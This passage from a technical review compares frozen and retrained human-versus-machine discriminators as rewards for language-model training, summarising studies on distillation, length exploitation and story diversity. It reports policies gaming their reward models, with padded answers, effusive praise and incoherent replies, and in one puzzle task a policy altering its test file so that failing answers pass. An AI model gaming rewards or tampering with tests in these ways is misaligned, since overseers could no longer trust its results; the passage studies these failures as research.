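More recent measurements broadly agree. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models overuse participial clauses and nominalizations in every kind of text examined, except for Qwen models on creative prompts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had half as many pronouns as people's own essays and a third more adjectives. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in the corresponding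 collection of human text.

None of these studies trained a policy against a judge, so how hard each feature is to copy can only be inferred. Single words look easiest. If people use a swear word 100 times as often as the model does, one occurrence can raise an ideal log-odds score by as much as 4.6 points (the natural logarithm of 100). Changing the mix of clause types takes more rewriting, and keeping a long story coherent takes much more. A policy will probably learn the easier changes first.

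Variety is a harder case because it is a property of a collection of texts, and the judge scores one reply at a time. A policy could therefore copy every measurable feature of a single human text and still repeat itself across prompts.

The harm from overshooting also depends on whether the policy has to drop a feature or add one. A policy that overuses "tapestry" can at most stop using the word, which does little harm because people hardly use it. When the policy has to add swear words or personal remarks, there is no comparable limit. A frozen judge could push them far past the human rate, as with the quirk in the earlier worked example.

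These training studies describe models exploiting their judges with effusive praise, fluent replies that ignore the conversation and, with other kinds of judge, long replies. They do not describe the typos or slang one might expect. In Echo-N1, curators had corrected typing errors and removed verbal tics from the human dialogues, so the trained judges would have had few examples of either to learn from. A judge trained on raw chat logs might well reward typos, but this remains a guess until somebody documents a run in which it happens.

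### Imitating a particular person

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, put a narrower question to their judge, asking which of two replies a particular person wrote. The policy, Qwen3-8B, imitated users of a chat assistant or members of Reddit forums. The judge was a fixed copy of a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It received the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the policy's reply, and gave a rating from 1 (the real reply looks human) to 7 (the policy's does). The reward was

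reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A rating of 4, the midpoint, means parity, so the policy is rewarded for going up to one point past it but no further. Wang and colleagues introduced this cap because the policy had exploited the judge in preliminary experiments. They reasoned that replies which seem much more human than the real person's are a sign of exploitation, the same kind of reversal that an AUC below 0.5 reveals. They also penalized replies that were too long or too short compared with the real one. On Reddit, replies between 0.8 and 1.1 times the real length received no length penalty.

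The judge's prompt listed misspellings, punctuation and profanity among the habits to compare with the user's earlier messages. So the model could legitimately earn reward for copying a typo if the person it was imitating makes such typos.

With these precautions, the policy produced replies that people chose over the real ones 57% of the time on chat and 50% on Reddit. Each figure comes from 600 judgments and has a margin of error of about 5 points. The fine-tuned model that training started from scored 49% and 41%. These gains are good evidence that a frozen judge can help, because the people who compared the replies played no part in the reward.

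However, perfect imitation would give 50%, so 57% is slightly too high. The policy may exaggerate something that readers associate with human writing. The readers were also fallible, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched or beat them at identifying the real reply in most conditions.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) reports a far worse result with a different kind of judge. This judge gave the policy's reply up to one point for how closely it matched the meaning of the real reply and up to one point for how much of the real reply's information it kept. It did not estimate who wrote the reply. The judge and the starting policy were both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model.

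After 1,000 training steps, the judge's score reached about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the policy reasoned before replying. In blind comparisons on 100 samples, human annotators preferred the original model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time before training, but after training they never preferred either version's reply. The replies had become wordy and full of needless affirmations. The policy also became worse at predicting the real replies, whose average log-probability fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it.

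Wang and colleagues also trained a baseline policy on a similarity reward, and it did not collapse. People chose its replies 50% of the time on chat and 52% on Reddit. Their judge was more than 100 times the size of Gandhi and colleagues' judge, and their policy had already been fine-tuned on real replies. Either factor could explain the different results, but freezing alone can't, because both judges were frozen.

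### True quality rises, then falls

The standard description of such failures comes from work on human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. When they optimized policies against the proxies, the proxy scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

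They plotted the results against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score followed

change in true score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the policy is worse than when it started. Larger proxies generally allowed more improvement. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

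The collapse that Gandhi and colleagues observed resembles the far end of this curve. WorldPM's failure suggests that test accuracy does not indicate where the peak lies, and the proxy's own score does not either. Finding the peak requires an independent measure, such as human comparisons during training. Scores from public AI-text detectors likewise stop being useful once someone trains a model against them.

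In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the policy could lose true quality only because the proxy differed from the stand-in. But under a weak KL penalty, even a perfect human-versus-machine classifier can cause the same loss, as in the quirk example. A better judge would therefore delay some failures but not affect others.

### Early doubts about human text as the target

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried a discriminator that distinguished human from model text and found no promising gain on benchmarks. This early null result is weak because the discriminator may have been poor, or the benchmarks may have measured abilities that have little to do with sounding human.

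Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, then trained a classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's outputs from those of the same model before fine-tuning. They used the fine-tuned model's outputs as positive examples instead of the demonstrations because demonstrations and model outputs come from different writers. A classifier trained to separate those two can succeed by recognizing the writer, and a policy can then exploit the features that identify the writer.

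Because both sets of text come from nearly the same model, they differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed. The density ratio now compares the model after fine-tuning with the model before it, so a high score means the response goes further in the direction fine-tuning moved the model.

This choice means the classifier can't reward a valuable human habit that fine-tuning failed to teach, because the positive examples lack it. The classifier may also reward the model for showing more of a superficial quirk that fine-tuning taught.

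According to Wiliński and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar used the fixed classifier to pick the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model, and left repeated retraining to future work. Selection can only return a response that the model has already written, so it exploits the classifier's errors much less than reinforcement learning does. The score's success at selecting responses on helpfulness and harmlessness data is therefore limited evidence that it would remain reliable as a training reward.

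### Frozen or merely weak?

None of these runs can show that freezing the judge caused the failure. In Echo-N1, the prompted models had poor accuracy on ordinary texts, which suggests a weak judge, and replacing the first judge with another frozen one was enough to avoid an obvious collapse.

The context-free judge was accurate on both test sets and still failed. Retraining would have added the policy's incoherent replies as new negatives, but the judge never received the conversation, so no amount of retraining could have taught it that a reply ignored what came before. It might have learned to detect some other feature of those replies, and the policy might then have dropped that feature and stayed incoherent. Testing whether retraining would have helped would require a second run with the same judge, policy and data, changing only whether the judge was retrained.

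## Matched experiments with frozen and retrained classifiers

Chi and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues each compared training against a frozen discriminator with training against a retrained one. In both studies, a policy that started from a fine-tuned model began to write very long answers when the discriminator was frozen, but not when it was retrained. Wiliński and colleagues also found conditions in which freezing did little harm, so the outcome doesn't depend only on whether the discriminator is retrained.

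### Generative adversarial distillation

Chi and colleagues call their method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Their students were five open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

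Training makes three passes over the data. The first is a warm-up, in which the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell them from the student's own. In the other two, the student trains by reinforcement learning while the discriminator keeps updating. The run takes about 2,400 steps, roughly 1,600 of them adversarial.

The table gives the grades GPT-4o assigned to answers on held-out prompts from the same collection, and the mean length of those answers in tokens. A grade of 50 means parity with a reference answer. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, with answers averaging 329 tokens.

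| Student | Grade before training | Grade after fine-tuning | Grade after GAD | Length after fine-tuning | Length after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student. Human annotators also favored GAD for the three students they examined. In almost every comparison with the original or the fine-tuned model, they preferred the GAD student's answer on more than half of the prompts and the other model's on fewer than 30%.

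Chi and colleagues report no sign of reward exploitation with the retrained discriminator, but the students trained with it came to write longer answers. The fine-tuned students nearly matched GPT-5-Chat's average length, while the GAD students exceeded it by 13% to 33%. The students whose answers lengthened most also had the largest gains in grades. The Qwen students' answers were 94 to 120 tokens longer than after fine-tuning, and their grades were 1.4 to 1.6 points higher. For the Llama students, the differences were 43 and 75 tokens and about half a point. Model judges often favor longer answers, so length may explain part of the gain, but five students from two families are too few to be sure.

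Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each student every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o grade among those whose answers had an acceptable length. This choice also favors good results, because the figures describe the best point of a run and would not show if answers grew longer later.

Others have since tested GAD, with mixed results. *Distillation without the dark* (2026), by Baseten, a company that sells training infrastructure, reports a smaller replication with about 20,000 GPT-5.2 answers and a 4-billion-parameter student. Answer length stayed stable over 2,400 adversarial training steps. This only weakly supports retraining the discriminator, because Baseten ran no frozen discriminator for comparison, updated only the last layer of the retrained one, and capped answer length during the warm-up.

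*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that GAD improved its student less than other methods that train on the student's own text. The paper suggests that a discriminator can tell a weak student from its teacher so easily that it gives all the student's answers similar scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) found that, throughout training, the spread of scores within a group of answers was very small in roughly 8.5% to 15% of groups, depending on the threshold. GRPO divides by that spread, which amplifies small differences, so even in a run that looks stable, some updates may be based on score differences that mean little.

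### GAD with a frozen discriminator

For the frozen run, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the student for one pass, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward, and its answers reached 1,300 tokens, about four times GPT-5-Chat's average. Chi and colleagues report no such growth in the retrained run over thousands of steps.

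The KL penalty was probably the same in both runs. Chi and colleagues describe a single training objective for the student, which the frozen run also used, and give one set of values for it, with eight answers per prompt and β = 0.001. They list no separate learning rate or number of steps for the frozen run, but a difference in the amount of training could hardly explain its failure, because it failed long before the retrained run had finished.

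The discriminators are a bigger problem for the comparison, because they differed before the student's reinforcement learning began. The discriminator that Chi and colleagues later froze had trained for two passes against an unchanging student, while the one they kept retraining had trained for one pass against a changing student. A discriminator that trains longer on a narrow set of negatives may come to rely on peculiarities of that set, which could make it easier to exploit. A cleaner test would have frozen the retrained run's own discriminator at the end of the warm-up.

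Chi and colleagues also rely on answer length alone to support their claim that the student exploited the frozen classifier. They give no GPT-4o grade for the frozen run, so the comparison doesn't show how much quality the student lost, or whether it had improved before step 300. Elsewhere they chose checkpoints by grade and length, and if they had done so here, they might have found a good student from early in the frozen run.

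It is also unclear why long answers scored well. The discriminator is a language model with billions of parameters, so nobody can tell what it rewards by inspecting them. Judging by the fine-tuned students in the table, the student's answers were probably about as long as the teacher's when the discriminator trained on them.

### A discriminator with eight named features

Wiliński and colleagues use a discriminator whose weights a person can inspect. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), converts each answer to eight numbers:

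- a helpfulness grade and a harmlessness grade, both from the model Gemma 3 27B
- the shares of the answer that belong to each of five topics, as estimated by a statistical model of word use
- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048

A logistic regression then combines these eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 weights in all.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, and a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to answer both.

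This comparison is better controlled than GAD's. Within each pair, both runs start from the same model, fit the first discriminator by the same procedure, and train the policy for 1,250 steps at β = 0.01. The frozen run skips the later refits.

The clearest failure was in the pair that started from a fine-tuned model. The frozen discriminators had the following weights on length and on length multiplied by each of the two grades.

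| Term | Weight, adult | Weight, child |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +2.57 | +3.75 |
| Length squared | +2.75 | +0.88 |
| Length × helpfulness | −1.78 | −4.52 |
| Length × harmlessness | +2.68 | +4.32 |

These weights act on the log-odds that an answer is a demonstration. For an answer of about 570 tokens, the first two terms add roughly 0.2 points for every 100 extra tokens. When length increases from 574 to 1,480 tokens, they add about 2.4 points for adults and 2.1 for children, which multiplies the estimated odds by roughly 11 and 8. The products with the helpfulness and harmlessness grades largely offset each other when the two grades are similar, but the products with the topic shares also matter, so these figures only approximate the full effect of length.

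The policy moved in the direction these weights suggest. Its average answer grew from 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50, although the demonstrations averaged 532. AUC fell to 0.094 for adults and 0.057 for children, an average of 0.076. In the retrained run, average length grew from 553 to 648 tokens, and AUC ended at 0.546 for adults and 0.533 for children.

The frozen run's longer answers were also worse. In the comparisons by Wiliński and colleagues described earlier, the model trained with fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the time against the original instruct model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before any fine-tuning). Further training against the retrained discriminator raised this win rate to 85.8%, while further training against the frozen one lowered it to 58.1%. In a direct comparison, the retrained run's policy beat the frozen run's 84.2% of the time (95% interval 81.0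 to 87.0). A judge's bias toward long answers can't explain this result, because the policy with the longer answers lost.

It is unclear from the weights why the discriminator favored length. The demonstrations were not longer on average than the fine-tuned policy's answers, and before any refit the retrained run's discriminator had an AUC of 0.522, barely better than guessing. The frozen run used the same fitting procedure, so its discriminator probably had just as little signal to learn from. A few very long demonstrations may have produced the positive weights, since the policy's answers were capped at 2,048 tokens and GPT-5.1's answers in the data were not. Chance differences between the two samples could also have produced them.

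In the earlier quirk example, the classifier correctly treated the quirk as evidence of a human author, but the policy overused it. Here the discriminator was probably wrong about long answers in general. It had been trained on two sources with nearly equal average lengths, and the policy then moved to lengths uncommon in both. The positive weights on squared length made the error worse, because each additional token added more to the log-odds than the one before.

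### How refitting removes the reward for length

Refitting works by changing the length weight whenever the policy's answers and the demonstrations differ in length. If the regression is trained by small steps on the logistic loss, each step changes that weight in proportion to

average of (1 − D) × length over demonstrations − average of D × length over policy answers

When the discriminator can barely separate the two sources, D is close to 0.5 for every answer. The expression is then about half the difference between the demonstrations' average length and the policy's. If the policy's answers are longer on average, the expression is negative and the weight falls.

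In the retrained run, this should lead to the following sequence.

1. The discriminator starts with a positive weight on length. Among the four answers the policy writes to a prompt, the longer ones tend to get higher scores, so the policy update makes long answers more probable.
2. The next answers are longer, and they join the discriminator's training data as negatives.
3. Suppose recent answers average 800 tokens, or 0.39 after division by 2,048, while the demonstrations average 532, or 0.26. Length now points toward the policy instead of the demonstrations, so the refit lowers its weight.
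4. Longer answers gain less from their length in the next round of scoring. At zero net effect, extra length earns nothing, and below zero it costs reward.
5. If the policy's answers become shorter than the demonstrations, the difference changes sign and the next refit raises the weight again.

Wiliński and colleagues refit the discriminator at every step after the first five, so the policy can't change much between refits. This fits the earlier prediction that frequent refits should make training steadier.

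Retraining the classifier reduced the drift toward longer answers but did not eliminate it. The retrained policy's answers ended about 22% longer than the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues also measured the distance between the two length distributions, which is roughly how many tokens one would have to add to or remove from a typical answer to make them match. This distance grew from about 31 to 154 tokens over the retrained run, while the frozen run ended at 948 tokens for adults and 987 for children. The small remaining drift resembles the modest lengthening of the GAD students' answers.

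### Where freezing did little harm

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from the original instruct model. They also repeated it from both starting points with length removed from the discriminator's features. The distances and AUC values below come from the runs that included length. Each pair of figures lists adults first, then children.

| Starting model | Discriminator | Length distance from demonstrations (tokens) | AUC | Win rate with length | Win rate without length |
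|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Frozen | 948 / 987 | 0.094 / 0.057 | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Retrained | 174 / 133 | 0.546 / 0.533 | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Instruct | Frozen | 92 / 53 | 0.567 / 0.657 | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Instruct | Retrained | 102 / 39 | 0.647 / 0.722 | 72.1% | 84.6% |

Without the length feature, the two schedules differed by only 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points, well within the uncertainty of the win rates. The policy, data and training method were otherwise the same, so the 28-point gap in the fine-tuned pair came from freezing a discriminator that could reward length, rather than from freezing alone.

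Length may be unusually easy to exploit because a policy can add text without improving anything. The topic shares add up to 100%, so raising one lowers another, and the two grades have a maximum of 10. These limits restrict how far a frozen weight on the shares or grades can push the policy. The two win-rate columns come from separate rounds of judging, and Wiliński and colleagues advise against comparing them.

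The pair that started from the instruct model is an exception for a different reason. Its discriminators did include length, but the frozen run ended about as close to the demonstrations' lengths as the retrained one, and its AUC stayed above 0.5. The retrained run's policy won 53.4% of direct comparisons with the frozen run's. The 95% interval, 48.9% to 57.8%, includes 50%, so the judge showed no clear preference.

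One likely explanation is that the instruct model still had a lot to learn. At the start of the retrained run, the discriminator separated its answers from the demonstrations with an AUC of 0.831, compared with 0.522 for the fine-tuned model. A frozen discriminator that has learned real differences can guide the policy for some time before its errors dominate. After fine-tuning, few real differences remain, so errors make up more of the score. GAD's frozen run also started from a fine-tuned student, which fits this explanation. If it is right, retraining the discriminator matters most after the policy has been fine-tuned, which is also when Wiliński and colleagues got their best results. This is still a guess, because there was only one run in each condition.

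The retrained discriminator wasn't the better reward for every model. Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies on a fixed reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness grades, without a discriminator. Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen model, the policy trained on the fixed reward won 73.8% of comparisons with the original model, while the policy trained with the retrained discriminator won 85.8%. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the order reversed, and the fixed reward produced a win rate of 75.9%, against 61.8% for the discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues recommend retraining because it corrected the length shortcut, but they don't claim that it always improves win rates.

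### Few runs and a weak penalty

Neither study reports repeated frozen and retrained runs with different random seeds. Wiliński and colleagues' intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The large failures are unlikely to be due to the choice of seed, since answers grew to more than twice their starting length in one study and to about four times the teacher's average in the other. The near-ties are less certain, because another seed might well show a difference of a few points in either direction.

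Using the same KL penalty for both runs probably favors the retrained discriminator, because the penalties in both studies are too weak to stop a frozen one from pushing the policy past the demonstrations. Neither study tuned the penalty separately for the frozen run or stopped that run at its best checkpoint. The experiments therefore show that a frozen discriminator fails sooner at the same weak penalty, but not how well a carefully tuned frozen run could do.

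In both studies, models wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. GAD's human annotators compared the student from the retrained-discriminator run with the original and fine-tuned models, but not with the student from the frozen run. With human demonstrations, a policy might learn other shortcuts, such as using slang or making typing errors. Retraining the discriminator should also work against these if it can detect them, but neither study tested this.

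Length exploitation is among the easiest failures for refitting to correct, because length is a single number that the PARED discriminator receives directly, and one batch of long answers is enough to change the weight it gives to length. Other failures may be harder to correct. For example, Echo-N1's policy learned to ignore the conversation, which its context-free judge never received. Even length can remain a problem when the discriminator is retrained. Wiliński and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues found that retrained discriminators working from raw story text exploited length and destabilized training.

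### Fixed and retrained judges of correctness

Two studies of other kinds of reward give some independent support for retraining, though neither uses a human-versus-machine classifier. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to point out a likely error in each output, and an external checker then confirmed or rejected the error. With a frozen critic, a model writing short biographies got a slightly higher share of its facts right than with a retrained one (82.5% against 81.7%), but only because it wrote less, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

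*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and retrained reward models that judge answers to math problems against a reference answer. The policy's average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 38.9% with the fixed model and rose to 58.0% with the retrained one. With the fixed model, the training reward rose nearly to its maximum around step 120, just as accuracy on one benchmark collapsed.

In both studies, retraining also gave the judge new information about correctness. Wu and colleagues updated their critic with the checker's verdicts, and Hong and colleagues used a rule-based checker to identify correct and incorrect solutions. The new labels for a human-versus-machine discriminator record only whether a human or a machine wrote each text. Retraining on them can correct errors about which features distinguish the demonstrations, but it adds no information about which of those features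 make an answer good.

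## What happens in training when the classifier keeps changing

Retraining the classifier limits reward exploitation, but the policy must then learn from a reward that keeps changing. Some research groups report smooth training for more than a thousand steps, while others report large swings in story length or rewards that turn into noise. Stability probably depends more on the demonstrations, the text the classifier reads and how quickly the classifier adapts than on the classifier's size or the length of the run.

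### Three failures and how to measure them

"Instability" can mean several problems, and a run can have one without the others.

A property of the text, such as length, can oscillate. The policy might write longer and longer stories until the classifier learns to classify long stories as machine-written, then shorter and shorter ones until it classifies long stories as human again. A plot of average length at each training step would show this. The reward doesn't show it reliably, because scores from different versions of the classifier aren't comparable.

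The policy can lose diversity. Each story may look human while the whole collection repeats a few themes, so researchers have to measure diversity across many outputs. They can count distinct word pairs, or label each output's tone and calculate the entropy of the labels. Entropy is highest when all the labels are equally common and zero when every output has the same label.

The reward can also vanish or become noisy. It vanishes when all of the policy's outputs get nearly the same score. This happens when the classifier recognizes the policy's text so easily that everything scores near zero, or when the policy matches the demonstrations so well that everything scores near 0.5. The classifier's accuracy distinguishes the two cases, since it is close to 100% in the first and 50% in the second. Wiliński and colleagues point out that the signal has to weaken as the policy approaches the demonstrations,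 so a vanishing reward late in a run may be a sign of success. A reward is noisy when it varies for reasons unrelated to the text, and GRPO can turn a vanishing reward into a noisy one because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

### Text GANs before pretrained models

All of these problems appeared in earlier work on text GANs, which applied Goodfellow and colleagues' generator and discriminator to writing. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used a discriminator that could score only complete sentences, so it estimated the value of an unfinished sentence by completing it many times at random and averaging the discriminator's scores.

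Wu, Li and Yu (2021) write in *TextGAIL* that SeqGAN's gradients had high variance, meaning that two batches of samples from the same generator could produce very different updates. They attribute the high variance in this kind of training to the discriminator changing while the generator learns from it. Random sampling would cause some variance even with a frozen discriminator, so retraining is probably only part of the reason.

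Early text GANs also seemed better than they were. Earlier work often compared them with models trained by maximum likelihood, the objective used in supervised fine-tuning, and sampled those models only at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature makes a model favor its most probable words more strongly, which gives cleaner but less varied text. A GAN that had lost diversity could therefore beat a maximum-likelihood model at temperature 1 on quality for that reason alone. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) plotted quality against diversity across a range of temperatures, and the maximum-likelihood models had the better trade-off on every metric it examined.

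Most text GANs of that period started from a maximum-likelihood model and added a little adversarial training, often at a low learning rate. They may have stayed stable mainly because the adversarial training hardly changed them. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a small recurrent network, ScratchGAN, without the maximum-likelihood stage.

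A discriminator that judged whole sentences would have given this network no useful reward at first, because it could easily have recognized every generated sentence as fake. ScratchGAN's discriminator therefore scored the sentence after each new word:

reward for a word = 2D − 1

Here D is the estimated probability that the sentence so far comes from real text, so the reward lies between −1 and 1. The update for each word used the rewards from that word onward, giving less weight to later ones. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also used large batches and subtracted a running average of past rewards, which both reduce the variance of the gradient.

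ScratchGAN came close to a maximum-likelihood model on measures of quality and diversity, but not on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. On a collection of news sentences, its perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the maximum-likelihood model and 5,725 for random guessing. A perplexity of 154 means the model predicts the next word about as well as a random guess among 154 equally likely words. The comparison favors maximum likelihood, which optimizes this measure directly, but a large gap still suggests that ScratchGAN gave too little probability to many real sentences, a loss of diversity that samples alone may not reveal.

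Measures based on samples can be badly misleading. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested a simple model that chooses each word based on the previous four. Its samples were very poor, but they scored 20.67 on BLEU-5, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with real text. Real sentences scored 20.73.

### What pretrained models changed

TextGAIL used pretrained models for both its generator (GPT-2, 117 million parameters) and its discriminator (RoBERTa, 125 million). Because the generator writes fluent sentences from the start, the discriminator can't tell its text from human writing by broken grammar alone. The discriminator has also learned a good deal about language in pretraining, which should make its scores more reliable.

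Pretraining was not enough by itself. Wu and colleagues found that putting pretrained models into the earlier methods failed, partly because the gradients still varied too much. They made three changes to steady the training:

- The discriminator compared a generated text with a real one for the same prompt. The generator's reward was the estimated probability that its text was the real one.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, limited how much each update could change the generator.
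- Human-written texts made up 30% of the generator's training batches at first, with a fixed reward of 2.0. This share then declined.

For each of four tasks, human raters made 500 comparisons between TextGAIL's text and that of a GPT-2 model trained only by maximum likelihood.

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred maximum likelihood | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
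| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentences using given concepts | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

TextGAIL had a clear advantage only on the two tasks with a prompt, where diversity also improved. Averaged over three random seeds, the share of distinct word pairs rose from 8.7% to 10.0% for sentences and from 41.1% to 46.8% for story endings. This is decent evidence that adversarial training doesn't have to reduce variety.

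However, the improvement can't all be attributed to the discriminator, because rewarding the generator for human-written texts is close to ordinary fine-tuning. The texts were also very short, averaging about 11 words in the two tasks where TextGAIL did better. On news sentences, which averaged 27 words, even the automatic measures showed no significant gain. Wu and colleagues suspect that longer texts made the discriminator's reward less reliable.

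### A classifier combined with a correctness check

Damani and colleagues tested their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), on whole stories and programs. VARL multiplies the discriminator's estimate D by the result of a pass-or-fail check.

The discriminator trains only on passing answers because its score has no effect on failing ones. So it has to learn how correct machine answers differ from the demonstrations, and can't succeed by recognizing obvious mistakes.

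| Task | Policy | Check | Text the discriminator reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Qwen2.5 7B | Unit tests | The problem, the faulty program and the fix | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% |
| Writing stories | Llama 3.1 8B | A judge model prefers the story to a human one | A summary of the story | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | Qwen2.5 3B | A test file that the policy can alter | The submitted files | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% |

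The check for stories is another model's judgment, so it is weaker than the name "verifiable" suggests. Damani and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge in training and GPT-5.5, with a different prompt, in the final evaluation.

They also trained policies on the check alone and on the discriminator alone. With the check alone, the policy fixed about as many bugs as with VARL but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. With the discriminator alone, it made small, human-like edits but fixed no more bugs than before. Small edits are easy to observe in the demonstrations but correctness is not, which fits the earlier point that human-or-machine labels carry no direct information about correctness.

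Multiplying the two rewards mattered most on the puzzle. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, an answer that cheated by altering the test file still earned a point for passing. With multiplication, its reward fell to nearly zero once the discriminator detected it. On bug fixing, the two methods worked about equally well.

### Raw stories and summaries

The clearest evidence of oscillation comes from an experiment in which Damani and colleagues changed only the text the discriminator read. It read either the full story or a summary, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, of features such as plot, style and tone.

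The discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. When the discriminator read summaries instead, training was steadier and the reward from the judge model was higher.

The swings in length could come from the discriminator adapting too slowly, though Damani and colleagues don't describe them step by step. If it needs several updates to adapt, it would keep rewarding length after the policy's stories had become longer than the human ones, and keep penalizing length after they had become too short.

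The two versions differed only in the discriminator's input, so this experiment is good evidence that the input can determine whether a run oscillates. It isn't evidence that summaries work better in general. A summary leaves out most of the sentence-level style, so the policy gets little pressure to match it. Gemini also both selects what goes into each summary and serves as the training judge, so its preferences may influence the reward in two ways.

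### A brief rise in cheating

The oscillation was milder on the countdown task. Around step 30, VARL's policy began to alter the test file more often, but the rate soon fell back to nearly zero. A policy trained with the check alone quickly learned to cheat and did not stop.

Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to classify cheating answers as machine-written, which reduced the reward for cheating. Refitting removed the reward for length in the same way in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, one correction was enough.

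The explanation seems incomplete, because 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. An ideal discriminator would mark cheating as machine-like only while it was more common among the policy's passing answers than among the demonstrations. If it were rarer, cheating would suggest that an answer was a demonstration, and the reward for it would rise. Exact imitation should therefore have left the policy cheating in about 10% of its passing answers, but the policy ended up cheating in only 1% of all its answers. Its cheating may have looked different from that of o4-mini, which wrote the demonstrations, so the discriminator could reject the policy's cheating without rejecting o4-mini's. Damani and colleagues don't claim that their method will always prevent cheating.

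### Keeping stories varied

A frozen classifier can't directly reward variety, but a retrained one can do so indirectly, by lowering the score of whatever the policy writes too often. If half of the policy's stories have an ominous tone but only a tenth of the human stories do, the next update should teach the classifier that an ominous tone suggests machine writing.

To test for this effect, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each model on 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and amount of dialogue. They measured the average entropy of the labels and their total variation distance from the labels of human stories:

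distance = ½ × sum of |policy's share − human share| over all values of a feature

A distance of 0 means that the shares are identical, and a distance of 1 means that they don't overlap at all.

The policy trained on the judge's verdict alone had the lowest entropy and was farthest from the human stories. More than half of its stories were ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones, so the distance on tone alone was above 0.4. About 30% of its stories were overwritten or too descriptive, a fault almost absent from the other models' stories. VARL's stories were much more varied and closer to the human mix, but its win rate was slightly lower. A stronger KL penalty did not give the same benefit.

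These results suggest that a retrained discriminator can counteract a narrow reward. The comparison did not include a frozen discriminator, so we can't tell whether retraining was necessary. The measure also resembles the training signal, because the discriminator read summaries of plot, style and tone, and GPT-5.5 labeled similar features. A policy could do well on these labels and still repeat the same phrases, or write nearly the same story each time it received the same prompt.

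### When the classifier can only guess

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes how the reward can become noise. Its method, RARO, uses one language model as both the policy and the critic (the paper's term for the discriminator). The critic reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and each role gets its own reward.

In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". The policy gets a reward of 1 if the label is "expert" and 0 otherwise. As the policy improves, the critic's task gets harder, and if the policy matched the expert exactly, the critic could only guess. In a group of eight equally good answers, about four would then get the reward by chance, and the update would favor them over the rest. Cai and colleagues observed unstable training with this version.

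At the same point, a discriminator that outputs a number would instead score all eight answers at about 0.5. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the policy would then hardly change.

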